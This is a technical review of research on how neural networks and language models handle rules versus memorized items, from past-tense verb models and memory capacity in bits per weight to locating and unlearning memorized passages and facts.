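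Joanisse and Seidenberg's 1999 model applied similar reasoning to the past tense. Damage to its semantic units hurt irregular verbs more, which makes sense because a network has to identify the verb *go* to produce *went*. Damage to its representation of sound mainly hurt the regular pattern. Westermann and Jones object that the "semantic" units contained no information about meaning. Each unit just identified one verb, so the designers had already built something close to a dictionary into the model.

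### A network that grows a second pathway

Westermann and Jones used a network whose parts come to specialize during training. At first, its input units, which represent the sound of a verb's stem, connect directly to the output units for the past tense. The training procedure then adds hidden units, each of which responds to a group of similar-sounding verbs. When the average error stops falling, it adds three more next to the hidden unit with the most accumulated error. This usually happens where similar-sounding verbs form their past tenses differently, as with *sink* and *blink*. Only the most active hidden unit contributes to the answer.

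Five networks trained on 1,271 verbs, 111 of them irregular, learned every past tense. Common verbs appeared more often in training. The networks ended with about 361 hidden units each, and a single unit served anywhere from one verb to 136.

To imitate brain imaging, the researchers measured how much activation flowed along each pathway. They multiplied each connection's weight by the activation entering it and added up the absolute values. They repeated the comparison with 76 of the verbs that Desai and colleagues had matched for complexity. The averages for one representative network were as follows.

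| Pathway and verbs | Regular | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, all verbs | 864.3 | 844.1 |
| Hidden, all verbs | 21.4 | 75.5 |
| Direct, matched verbs | 798.8 | 853.2 |
| Hidden, matched verbs | 31.0 | 58.9 |

With all the verbs included, this looks like a double dissociation: the direct pathway is more active for regular verbs and the hidden pathway for irregular ones. But the difference in the direct pathway is small, and it reverses in the matched set. A longer word turns on more input units and so sends more activation along the direct pathway. When Westermann and Jones divided each verb's direct activation by its number of active input units, irregular verbs again came out higher, at 36.0 against 30.6. (Their figures are not entirely consistent, since a separate table of correlations has regular verbs as slightly less complex.)

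The difference in the hidden pathway remained after matching. To explain it, the researchers tested which properties of a verb predicted its activation there. Frequency had the largest effect, followed by the number of enemies, such as *blink* for *sink*. Having more friends or a more complex sound reduced the activation slightly. Together, the four properties explained 50% of the variation.

Common verbs are easy to learn, but they come up so often that their small errors accumulate, and the procedure adds units wherever errors accumulate. As a result, some common regular verbs, including *look*, *ask* and *try*, used the hidden pathway unusually heavily. The partly regular verbs *sweep*, *creep* and *kneel*, by contrast, relied mainly on the direct pathway.

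Westermann and Jones conclude that regularity itself plays no causal role. In one sense this must be true, because the network was not given labels for which verbs were regular. However, when they added regularity to the four other predictors of hidden activation, it had the largest effect and raised the explained variation to 56%. They argue that adding *-ed* is by far the most common change in English, so the direct pathway learns it without help. That is plausible, but it means frequency and neighbours don't fully account for the split.

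In earlier tests of the same model, damage to the hidden pathway selectively affected irregular verbs, while damage to the direct pathway affected all verbs, regular ones somewhat more. So a network can develop a part where damage mainly affects irregular verbs, even though it learns every verb by the same procedure and the regular verb *look* also depends on that part. It is unclear how far this applies to transformers, because they have a fixed number of units and use many of them at once.

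### Rules and remembered examples in GPT-J

Researchers can compare language models with both theories by looking at how the models handle new words. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Some adjective endings are very regular, with *available* becoming *availability* and *selfish* becoming *selfishness*. Adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix, as in *sensitivity* and *manipulativeness*.

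The researchers fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training data. The Minimal Generalization Learner extracts rules from pairs of words and applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. The Generalized Context Model stores every example instead of extracting rules, and chooses the ending whose examples are, in total, most similar to the new word. Each model had two versions, one that counted every word once and one that counted every occurrence. They then invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and recorded how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

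| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't distinguish the theories because all four versions make identical predictions for them. For the variable endings, the model that stores examples and counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best. Given the invented word *pepulative*, the rule model predicts *-ity* because that is the most reliable choice after *-tive*. The example model predicts *-ness* because *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training data and *manipulativity* only 26 times. GPT-J also chose *-ness*. The example model's advantage is modest, and for *-ive* its difference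 from the better rule model was not statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular adjective endings and examples for the rest. They took real adjectives with only one attested noun and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the alternative. A rule should apply equally well to rare and common words. But for all ten endings they tested, including *-ish* and *-less*, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most ten times. The difference was smaller for more regular endings. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule, and that rule-like behaviour is one end of a continuum.

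This is good evidence that GPT-J has stored something about individual regular words, but it could also be using a rule. As Westermann and Jones note, a revised version of the two-mechanism theory predicts that speakers memorize common regular forms too. Language models also tend to give common words higher probabilities, so a word's frequency could strengthen a preference that a rule had already produced.

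Some evidence suggests that general patterns come first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small, an early language model, through its training and compared its predictions after different verbs. Verbs like *give* and verbs like *go* both take *to*, but *to* usually introduces a recipient after *give* and a place after *go*. GPT-2 separated these two classes about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within either class. With two other classes, the differences between and within classes appeared together. Differences between individual verbs never came first, although they did in a simple baseline that only counted which words occur together. GPT-J's memory for individual words may therefore be a refinement of broader patterns learned earlier.

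### Switching off parts of language models

Researchers use ablation to test whether a language model keeps regular and irregular forms in different places, because behaviour alone can't show this. Ablation means switching off part of a network, for instance by replacing its activations with zeros or with values from other inputs.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for a small set of attention heads that could choose the right verb form, such as *walks* rather than *walk* after "Alice", with the rest ablated. Attention heads are the separate units that make up each attention layer, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Africa ranked the heads by their individual effects and added them one by one. On the basic task, 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the whole model. For irregular verbs, the set grew to 97 heads and reached 82%, compared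 with 93% for the whole model. A few heads in the first and last layers took part in every version of the task, and ablating them sharply reduced performance.

Africa suggests that irregular verbs need so many heads because the model has to memorize their forms, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Its sample irregular item is *eats* versus *eat*, but *eat* is irregular only in the past tense. Putting a word such as "Surprisingly" before the subject also required 82 heads, with no irregular verb involved. The search could miss heads that matter only in combination, and it left out the MLPs. Even the intact model did little better than guessing on the basic task.

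*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a better template, although it did not test irregular words. The researchers compared real grammars, which are based on phrase structure, with invented ones based on word order. They ablated the 1% of neurons most important for each kind, and an equal number of random neurons as a control. Removing the neurons for phrase structure hurt performance on the real grammars significantly more than removing those for word order. The separation was clearer in larger models, and in English and Italian than in Japanese. Other researchers have used similar ablations to look for neurons tied to memorized text.

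Models may also differ in how far they separate two abilities. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studied attention heads that copy exact tokens from earlier in a text and heads that copy meanings and are useful for translation. Ablating the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b did not affect its ability to give synonyms. In Pythia-6.9b, the same ablation damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that the two abilities may not yet be fully separate in Pythia because it trained on far less text.

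A third approach removes words from the training data. Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, trained two small transformers on the past tenses of 3,958 Japanese verbs. One irregular group of 37 verbs caused 30% of the errors in one model and 43% in the other, so some irregular verbs were much harder than others. Zhang then removed each irregular group in turn. In one model, removing the 37 verbs raised accuracy from 97.73% to 99.75%, while removing all 157 irregular verbs raised it only to 98.95%. Zhang takes this as causal evidence that the small group disrupted the learning of other verbs.

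That conclusion is doubtful. Zhang removed the same verbs from the test, which would raise the score even if the model had learned no better. With a test set of about 396 verbs, the three percentages correspond to roughly nine, one and four errors, all from a single training run. Removing a group that contained just one verb also raised accuracy by a full percentage point. Moreover, this kind of ablation shows how verbs affect each other during training, not where a network stores them.

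### How to tell two stores from one graded system

A convincing experiment would need to separate regularity from frequency and neighbours. This is difficult because regular verbs tend to be rarer and to have more neighbours that form the past tense the same way and fewer that don't. Verbs like *look* and *blink* could help, because both are regular, but *look* is very common and *blink* resembles the irregular verbs *sink* and *drink*. In a graded system like Westermann and Jones's, such verbs should depend more than other regular verbs on the parts that support irregular ones. The two-store theory can allow for memorized copies of *looked* and *blinked*, but it predicts that the rule should still produce these forms if the store fails.

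Researchers could find the neurons or directions in a language model that matter most for irregular past tenses, and ablate more and more of them. They would then test irregular verbs, regular verbs like *look* and *blink*, rarer regular verbs that sound like other regular verbs, and invented verbs. The verbs should start with similar margins between the right answer and its closest competitor, because otherwise those with the smallest margins would fail first wherever the damage was. As a control, the researchers would ablate an equal number of random components.

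If the network has two stores, ablating the one for irregular verbs should make it regularize them, as in *goed*, without affecting any regular or invented verbs. Ablating the one for the rule should make it fail on invented verbs but still produce *went*. In a graded system, the first ablation should impair *look* and *blink* more than other regular verbs, and *slept*, which is partly regular, less than *went*. Neither Africa nor Zhang ran a test of this kind.

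A network might also store each irregular verb separately. Ablating the components that matter for *go* would then leave *sing* unharmed, and a search for one region shared by all irregular verbs would find nothing. The experiment should therefore test both the irregular verbs used to choose the components, in new sentences, and other irregular verbs. If the network failed only on the first group, that would mean individual exceptions can be removed even though the network has no common store for them.

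## How much capacity rules and facts take up

If a network stores each irregular verb separately, every new verb uses more capacity, while a rule uses the same amount no matter how many verbs it covers. We can measure the difference in bits. Picking out one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, so recording the result of a coin toss takes one bit and recording a choice among eight options takes three.

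### Counting the bits

Suppose a network has to add any two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums and 199 possible answers, so storing each answer separately would take about 7.6 bits, or 76,000 bits in all. For numbers up to 999, the table grows to a million sums and about 11 million bits. The method taught in school needs only a table for adding two digits and a carry, which has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry is one of 20 results, so the table takes about 860 bits. The instructions for moving from column to column add a little more, but the total is the same for numbers of any length.

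Unlike addition, random birth dates follow no rule that a network could learn instead of storing each one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and drew each birth date at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That gives 67,200 possible dates, so each one takes about 16 bits to store. Sixty dates take more room than the whole addition table, a thousand take about 16,000 bits, and a million take about 16 million.

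A fact takes slightly fewer bits to store when part of it is already known. Someone who knows which of the two centuries a person was born in needs 15 more bits instead of 16. Similarly, *slept* should take fewer bits than *went*, because the regular pattern already supplies its final /t/. These counts describe the shortest possible record, and a trained network may use more.

### A model with both rules and facts

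Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, put both kinds of material into one training set and calculated how well simple networks learn each. Every training example is a list of *d* numbers, **x**, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule:

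*y* = sign( **w**\* · **x** / √*d* )

Here **w**\* is a fixed list of *d* "teacher" weights that is not given to the learner. The rule multiplies each number in **x** by its teacher weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. With probability ε, a coin toss sets the label instead, and the examples labeled this way are the facts. The learner receives *n* examples, and the facts among them are not marked. The model can be solved for very large *n* and *d*, with the ratio α = *n*/*d* fixed.

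The memorization error is the share of facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong. The generalization error is the chance that it breaks the rule on a new input. Guessing gives 50% on both. A learner that found **w**\* exactly would never break the rule but would still get half the facts wrong.

A learner can't distinguish the facts from mistakes in the labels, which statisticians usually want a model to ignore. In this setup, however, memorizing the facts is half of the learner's task.

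### Why a linear model has to choose

The simplest learner has *d* weights, **w**, and outputs the sign of **w** · **x** for an input **x**. Training sets the weights by minimizing the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. This penalty is called regularization, and a larger λ makes the learner fit individual examples less closely.

A linear learner can adjust only one direction, **w**. The best direction for the rule is **w**\*, which gets half the facts wrong. Turning **w** to fit the facts turns it away from **w**\*, which changes the answers to new inputs. With squared error, the learner can recall every fact only if there are no more examples than dimensions. When the two numbers are equal, a learner that fits every example does no better than guessing on new inputs.

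### What spare capacity adds

Farné and colleagues then give the learner more weights. It first computes *p* fixed, random combinations of the inputs, passes each through a non-linear function, and learns one weight for each result. As *p* grows, this becomes kernel regression, which bases its answer on how similar an input is to each training example. The kernel is the formula for similarity. In this model, its effect depends on only two numbers, μ₁ and μ⋆, so a simple formula can represent each kernel:

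K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The overlap, ρ, is 1 between an input and itself, but about 1/√*d* between two random inputs in *d* dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, that is about 0.01, and its square is about 0.0001. In the first term, small overlaps with thousands of examples add up and let the learner extract the rule. The second term is negligible unless the same input appears again. The second term can therefore correct the answer for one training example and leave the others almost unchanged, much as a steep, narrow warp changes *pint* without changing *mint*.

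This removes the conflict in the linear learner. Any kernel with μ⋆ above zero recalls every fact when λ is close to zero, however many examples there are. A learner with a finite number of random features can do the same if *p* is large enough compared with *d*.

A model can recall every fact without learning the rule as well as possible. The formulas of Farné and colleagues give the errors below when 10% of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension. The erf and ReLU kernels are named after the non-linear functions behind them.

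| Learner | Rule error, λ near 0 | Fact error, λ near 0 | Rule error, best λ for the rule | Fact error, best λ for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| erf kernel | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU kernel | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Best-matched kernel | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

With the right λ, all four learn the rule equally well, and come close to the 20.1% that is the best any method could achieve. They differ in how many facts they lose in the process. The condition for the lowest rule error explains why:

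λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × ( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

Regularization and the non-linear part of the kernel both let the rule part miss some training labels, which keeps random labels from distorting the rule. The non-linear part then corrects those misses individually, but regularization leaves some as errors. When 10% of labels are facts, the right-hand side is 0.94μ₁². For the ReLU kernel, μ⋆² is only 0.36μ₁², so λ has to supply the rest, and some facts are lost. A kernel whose μ⋆² is exactly 0.94μ₁² needs no regularization. If μ⋆² is larger, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well, because λ cannot go below zero to compensate.

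The ideal ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² depends on the share of labels that are facts, but not on the amount of data. If half the labels are facts, the ideal ratio is 5.3. With squared error, a kernel can reach its lowest rule error while recalling every fact. No kernel can do this with hinge loss, which stops penalizing an answer once it is clearly on the right side.

Kernels also learn the rule slowly when some labels are random. With squared error and plenty of data, quadrupling the number of examples halves the rule error, whereas the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. Nobody knows whether any network can match that method and also recall the facts.

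### Networks that learn their own features

The theory covers learners whose features are fixed in advance, but ordinary neural networks learn theirs. To test the effect of this difference, Farné and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. Each automobile had a random label, which the network had to memorize. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off on these images, though two kernels that should have been equivalent in theory performed differently.

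The researchers then trained networks with two and four layers, without regularization, on 6,144 images, 1,228 of them automobiles. Each network had about 2.7 million weights. After training, they froze all the weights except the final set, the readout, and refitted the readout with many values of λ. For comparison, they also fitted readouts to the two-layer network's features from before training.

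With untrained features, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs mislabeled many of the automobiles. Training the two-layer network improved both results but did not eliminate the trade-off. In the four-layer network, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs also labeled every automobile correctly. Farné and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that depth is the cause, or explain how training produces such features.

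The photographs also make the task easier in one respect. All the facts are about automobiles, so a network can detect from the picture that the cat-and-dog rule doesn't apply. The word *pint* has no such feature marking it as an exception, and neither do the facts in the Gaussian version.

### Why rare cases are worth memorizing

In the Rules-and-Facts model, recalling a fact never helps with a new input. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that with realistic data it often does. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many groups by species, angle and setting. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will contain just one example from many of the rare groups.

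Suppose one of these groups makes up about 1/*n* of all photographs. More of its members are likely to turn up later, so memorizing the label of the one example improves accuracy. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorize the useless labels too, and sometimes even wrong ones, to avoid missing the useful ones.

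Feldman defines how far a learner has memorized an example's label as a difference between two probabilities:

P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

A reading network would probably pronounce *mint* correctly without having seen it in training, so *mint* would score near 0. *Pint*, an exception to the usual pronunciation, would score near 1, but so would a birth date, so this measure does not distinguish exceptions from arbitrary facts.

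Feldman illustrates how much accuracy a learner can lose by not memorizing. In his example there are 50,000 possible items, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is one-third as common as the first, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are items that occur only once. A learner that fails to fit them will make about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

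The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label from other examples and that memorizing one member of a group helps with the rest. For an arbitrary fact, the group may consist only of repeats of the same question. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting experiments on images and text, including *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey also cautions that the theoretical results may not carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new cases that combine several rare ones.

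### How much a language model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts fit into a language model. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Besides the name, each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together contain 47.6 bits of information. They count only the words that carry this information and subtract the model's remaining uncertainty. For example, if a model gives the correct birth date a probability of one in four, two bits of uncertainty remain, so it has stored 14 of the date's 16 bits.

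When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per weight. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, the models could use their stored facts to answer questions about the other half, although models at the limit of their capacity did somewhat worse.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, for models with 100,000 to 20 million weights trained on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They counted how many fewer bits they needed to write down each string using the trained model's predictions. Because the strings had no pattern, any saving had to come from memorization.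 Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not store data.

The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to recall a fact from a person's name in sentences with varied wording, and they also had to learn the wording, which the count leaves out. Morris and colleagues' models only had to continue strings that never varied, and they had far more training on each one. About 36,000 strings would fill a model with 6.9 million weights, and it would train on each string more than 50,000 times.

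Measured capacity differs for other kinds of material. Small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored about 0.78 bits per weight when they had to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a trained model, and found that one stored at least 2.00 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for factual storage, but the upper part of that range comes from random strings rather than facts.

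Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, which contains patterns a model can learn. They counted text as memorized only to the extent that a model predicted it better than a reference model trained on much more data. Models began to generalize once the training set exceeded their capacity, possibly because sharing patterns between examples saves space. This result compares training sets of different sizes, not earlier and later stages of training. The measure does not separate rules from facts, because a fact the reference model has also learned, such as Canberra being Australia's capital, counts as generalization.

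### Capacity and location

Capacity limits how few weights can hold a set of facts. A birth date takes about 16 bits, so at 2 bits per weight, a million dates need about 8 million weights, too many for a tiny group of neurons. A single date needs the capacity of only eight weights, but it could be stored through slight changes to millions of them.

In the four-layer image network, capacity gives a clue about where the labels are stored. The readout had only 432 features. Morris and colleagues note that earlier research found a single layer can store up to about 2 bits per weight, which limits this readout to fewer than 900 random labels. It gave the right label for all 1,228 automobiles, so the layers below it must have stored some of the information, though this doesn't show which of their weights matter.

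Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any MLP layers could store as much per weight as ordinary ones when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 repetitions, removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts, but a model with both kinds of layer may still rely mainly on its MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models near capacity often lost much more than the last layer's share of the knowledge when that layer was removed. The missing layer may also have been needed to read out facts stored in other layers.

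Farné and colleagues leave open whether transformers store facts in particular components, such as attention heads, but their random-feature learner shows how rules and facts can be separate without occupying separate neurons. How well it applies the rule depends on only *d* weighted combinations of its *p* weights, and each combination can involve all of them. When *p* is much larger than *d*, most other directions in the weights have almost no effect on the rule and can store facts. Deleting individual weights would then damage both, but changing only those other directions could erase facts and leave the rule almost intact. Researchers have measured the curvature of the loss to investigate whether trained language models have such directions.

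## Where memorized text and facts are found in language models

Researchers have mostly tried to locate memorized material in particular neurons, attention heads or layers rather than in directions in the weights. The material has included arbitrary labels, passages that a model can recite, and facts. Where they find it depends on the kind of material and on what they count as finding it.

### Arbitrary labels

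Around 2021, several researchers argued that image classifiers memorize odd examples in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They randomly changed 10% of the labels to a wrong class and trained a network until it had learned nearly all of them. They then reset one layer to its untrained weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled photographs, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

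The researchers then looked for individual neurons. In most layers, they counted a whole channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image, as one neuron. They switched off one neuron at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered most for one photograph and least for the others, until the network's prediction for that photograph changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled photograph and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. Switching them off also did less harm to predictions for other photographs when the label was wrong. In both cases, the neurons were scattered over several layers.

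The smaller number may not mean that wrong labels take up less space. When most similar examples have a different answer, as with irregular verbs, the model may produce the memorized answer by only a small margin, so less damage can change it. The experiment did not control for this.

Memorized labels in language tasks also seem to have no fixed place in the network. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) trained transformers to memorize wrong labels in 12 classification tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task.

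### Passages that a model can recite

A language model has memorized a passage verbatim if, given the opening, it can reproduce the rest word for word. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found 442 passages for which GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. These passages had larger gradients than other text in the lower layers, which are nearest the input.

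One attention head in a low layer stood out. It attended mainly to the rarest tokens in a passage, and Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use these tokens to identify the passage and look up the rest. Replacing the word "email" in the opening of one passage cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5.

The researchers then retrained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This made the model forget the passages at least as well as retraining every weight did, and changed its predictions of other text less. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. The result shows which weights can be edited effectively, but it is weaker evidence of where the text was stored, because a large gradient means by definition that a small change to the weight has a large effect on how well the model predicts the passage.

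Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how a model produces a memorized passage. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and many versions saved during training. From one saved version, they trained two copies on almost the same data, but only the first copy repeatedly saw a set of new passages. The second copy, which shows what the model would have done without those passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the first had memorized, so general knowledge of language was enough to predict those tokens.

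In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced activations from the opening of a memorized passage with activations from unrelated text and checked whether the next token changed. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, the word "thank" depended on the opening, but the following "you", which is easy to guess from "thank", did not. No single set of activations in the opening determined the whole continuation. They conclude that the model memorizes information about some tokens and fills in the others by ordinary language modelling.

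Copying activations from the model that had seen the passages into the one that had not could make the second model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. When it did produce the next token, most layers could use the second model's own weights more than half the time. In a few low layers, this worked only about 30% of the time, which suggests that those layers held more of the information specific to the passages.

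### Lower layers or upper layers

Two research groups had pointed to the lower layers, but Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest ones. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) suggests that the two results concern different kinds of passage. A model can guess some endings from the opening, for instance when the text repeats itself, but has to recall others.

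Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks on Pythia's attention patterns to distinguish recalled passages, guessed passages and text that was not memorized. The classifiers relied on the lower layers to recognize guessed passages and on the highest layers to recognize recalled ones. In the highest layers, each token drew on the few tokens just before it, which fits Huang and colleagues' idea that ordinary language modelling fills the gaps. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages Stoehr and colleagues had studied were computer code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess.

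Code cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed code and repetitive text from their sample and still found that the lower layers mattered most. They took 64 passages that Pythia-1B can recite and simulated a training step on each one at many points during training. They calculated how much the change to each weight would improve the model's prediction of that passage. The effects were spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers, and were strongest in the MLPs.

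The weights whose removal had the largest effect were mostly in the attention layers. Setting roughly 20,000 of the model's weights (0.002%) to zero stopped it from reciting any of the memorized passages and changed its loss on text it had not memorized by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

This one head is unlikely to contain the text of so many unrelated passages. Eichin and colleagues describe it as part of a shared mechanism for memorization, which the model may need to retrieve text stored elsewhere. They also counted a passage as recited only if 32 tokens in a row were exactly right, so a model can fail the test while still having most of the passage in its weights. Between 10% and 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized failed the test before anyone had changed the model,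 probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

### Facts as keys and values

Facts differ from passages in that a model can express them in many different wordings. The usual account of how a transformer stores them treats each MLP as a memory. A hidden neuron has a list of incoming weights, called its key, and a list of outgoing weights, called its value. The better the input matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation, *h*. The output of the MLP is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

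output = *h*₁**v**₁ + *h*₂**v**₂ + … + *h*ₙ**v**ₙ

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). "Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP. For example, a neuron whose key matches "The capital of Ireland is" could have a value that makes "Dublin" more likely.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that store individual facts. They used integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. For each fact, they found a small set of "knowledge neurons", and amplifying them made the correct answer more likely.

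That shows that the neurons influence the answer, but they may influence many other answers too. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used five search methods, including integrated gradients, to find the neurons that mattered most for one memorized passage. They then switched off those neurons and tested the model on that passage and on other memorized passages. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons in each layer switched off. Hard Concrete is a method that learns which neurons to switch off together.

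| Neurons switched off | Fall in accuracy on the chosen passage | Fall in accuracy on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |

All the methods did much better than chance, but those that erased more of the chosen passage also tended to do more damage to the other passages. In another model, GPT2-XL, the damaged text was often related to the chosen passage. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address made the model forget other addresses, and the same kind of damage occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether their search was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

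The neurons were also spread across layers. Chang and colleagues nearly always erased less of the passage when they switched off neurons in a single layer than when they switched off the same number chosen from every layer. The exception was the lowest layer they tested, where switching off neurons damaged all the memorized passages.

### Planting facts in known places

Researchers who search for where a model stores a fact have no known correct answer to check their results against. If one method locates the fact in certain neurons, comparing its result with another method's shows only whether the two agree. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding where a model will store a piece of information before they train the model on it.

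Chang and colleagues did this with definitions of things that became well known only after the models were trained, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They taught each definition to a separate copy of a model, changing only the outgoing weights of a few randomly chosen neurons. When they changed 0.1% of the neurons, the top 0.5% ranked by Hard Concrete included more than 80% of the changed neurons in three of the four models.

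In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and taught models with one billion and seven billion weights their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on facts about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all of them. The researchers applied leading unlearning methods to half of the groups. The models mostly stopped giving the answers, but the methods were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and the facts could still be recovered. When the researchers restricted a simple unlearning method to the weights assigned to those groups, it erased the facts and resisted attempts to recover them.

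The different results are compatible because the tasks differed. Hard Concrete had to find whole neurons holding a single definition, which the model had learned almost perfectly. The unlearning methods had to target individual weights scattered at random through a model, and finding weights was not their main purpose. Neither experiment shows where a model stores facts when it can use any weight.

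### Finding weights and masking them

Some unlearning methods first look for the weights that matter for the memorized material and then switch them off. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares many such methods and introduces several new ones. One of the new methods, Subnet, learns a mask that marks each weight as in or out of a small network responsible for the memorized passages, then sets the weights in that network to zero. This damages the model because many of those weights also help with other text.

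BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that matter for text the model has not memorized. The table shows the effect on two Pythia models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B: passages recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 8.7% | 31.75 | 13.7% | 26.98 |
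| Subnet (weights) | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

The penalty avoids most of the damage, so many of the weights that Subnet removes must be unnecessary for recitation. Choosing individual weights also works better here than choosing whole neurons, as expected if a neuron contributes to many things.

Deletion by Example Localization is similar, but it resets the weights that seem most critical to the examples to be forgotten and then fine-tunes them, rather than leaving them at zero.

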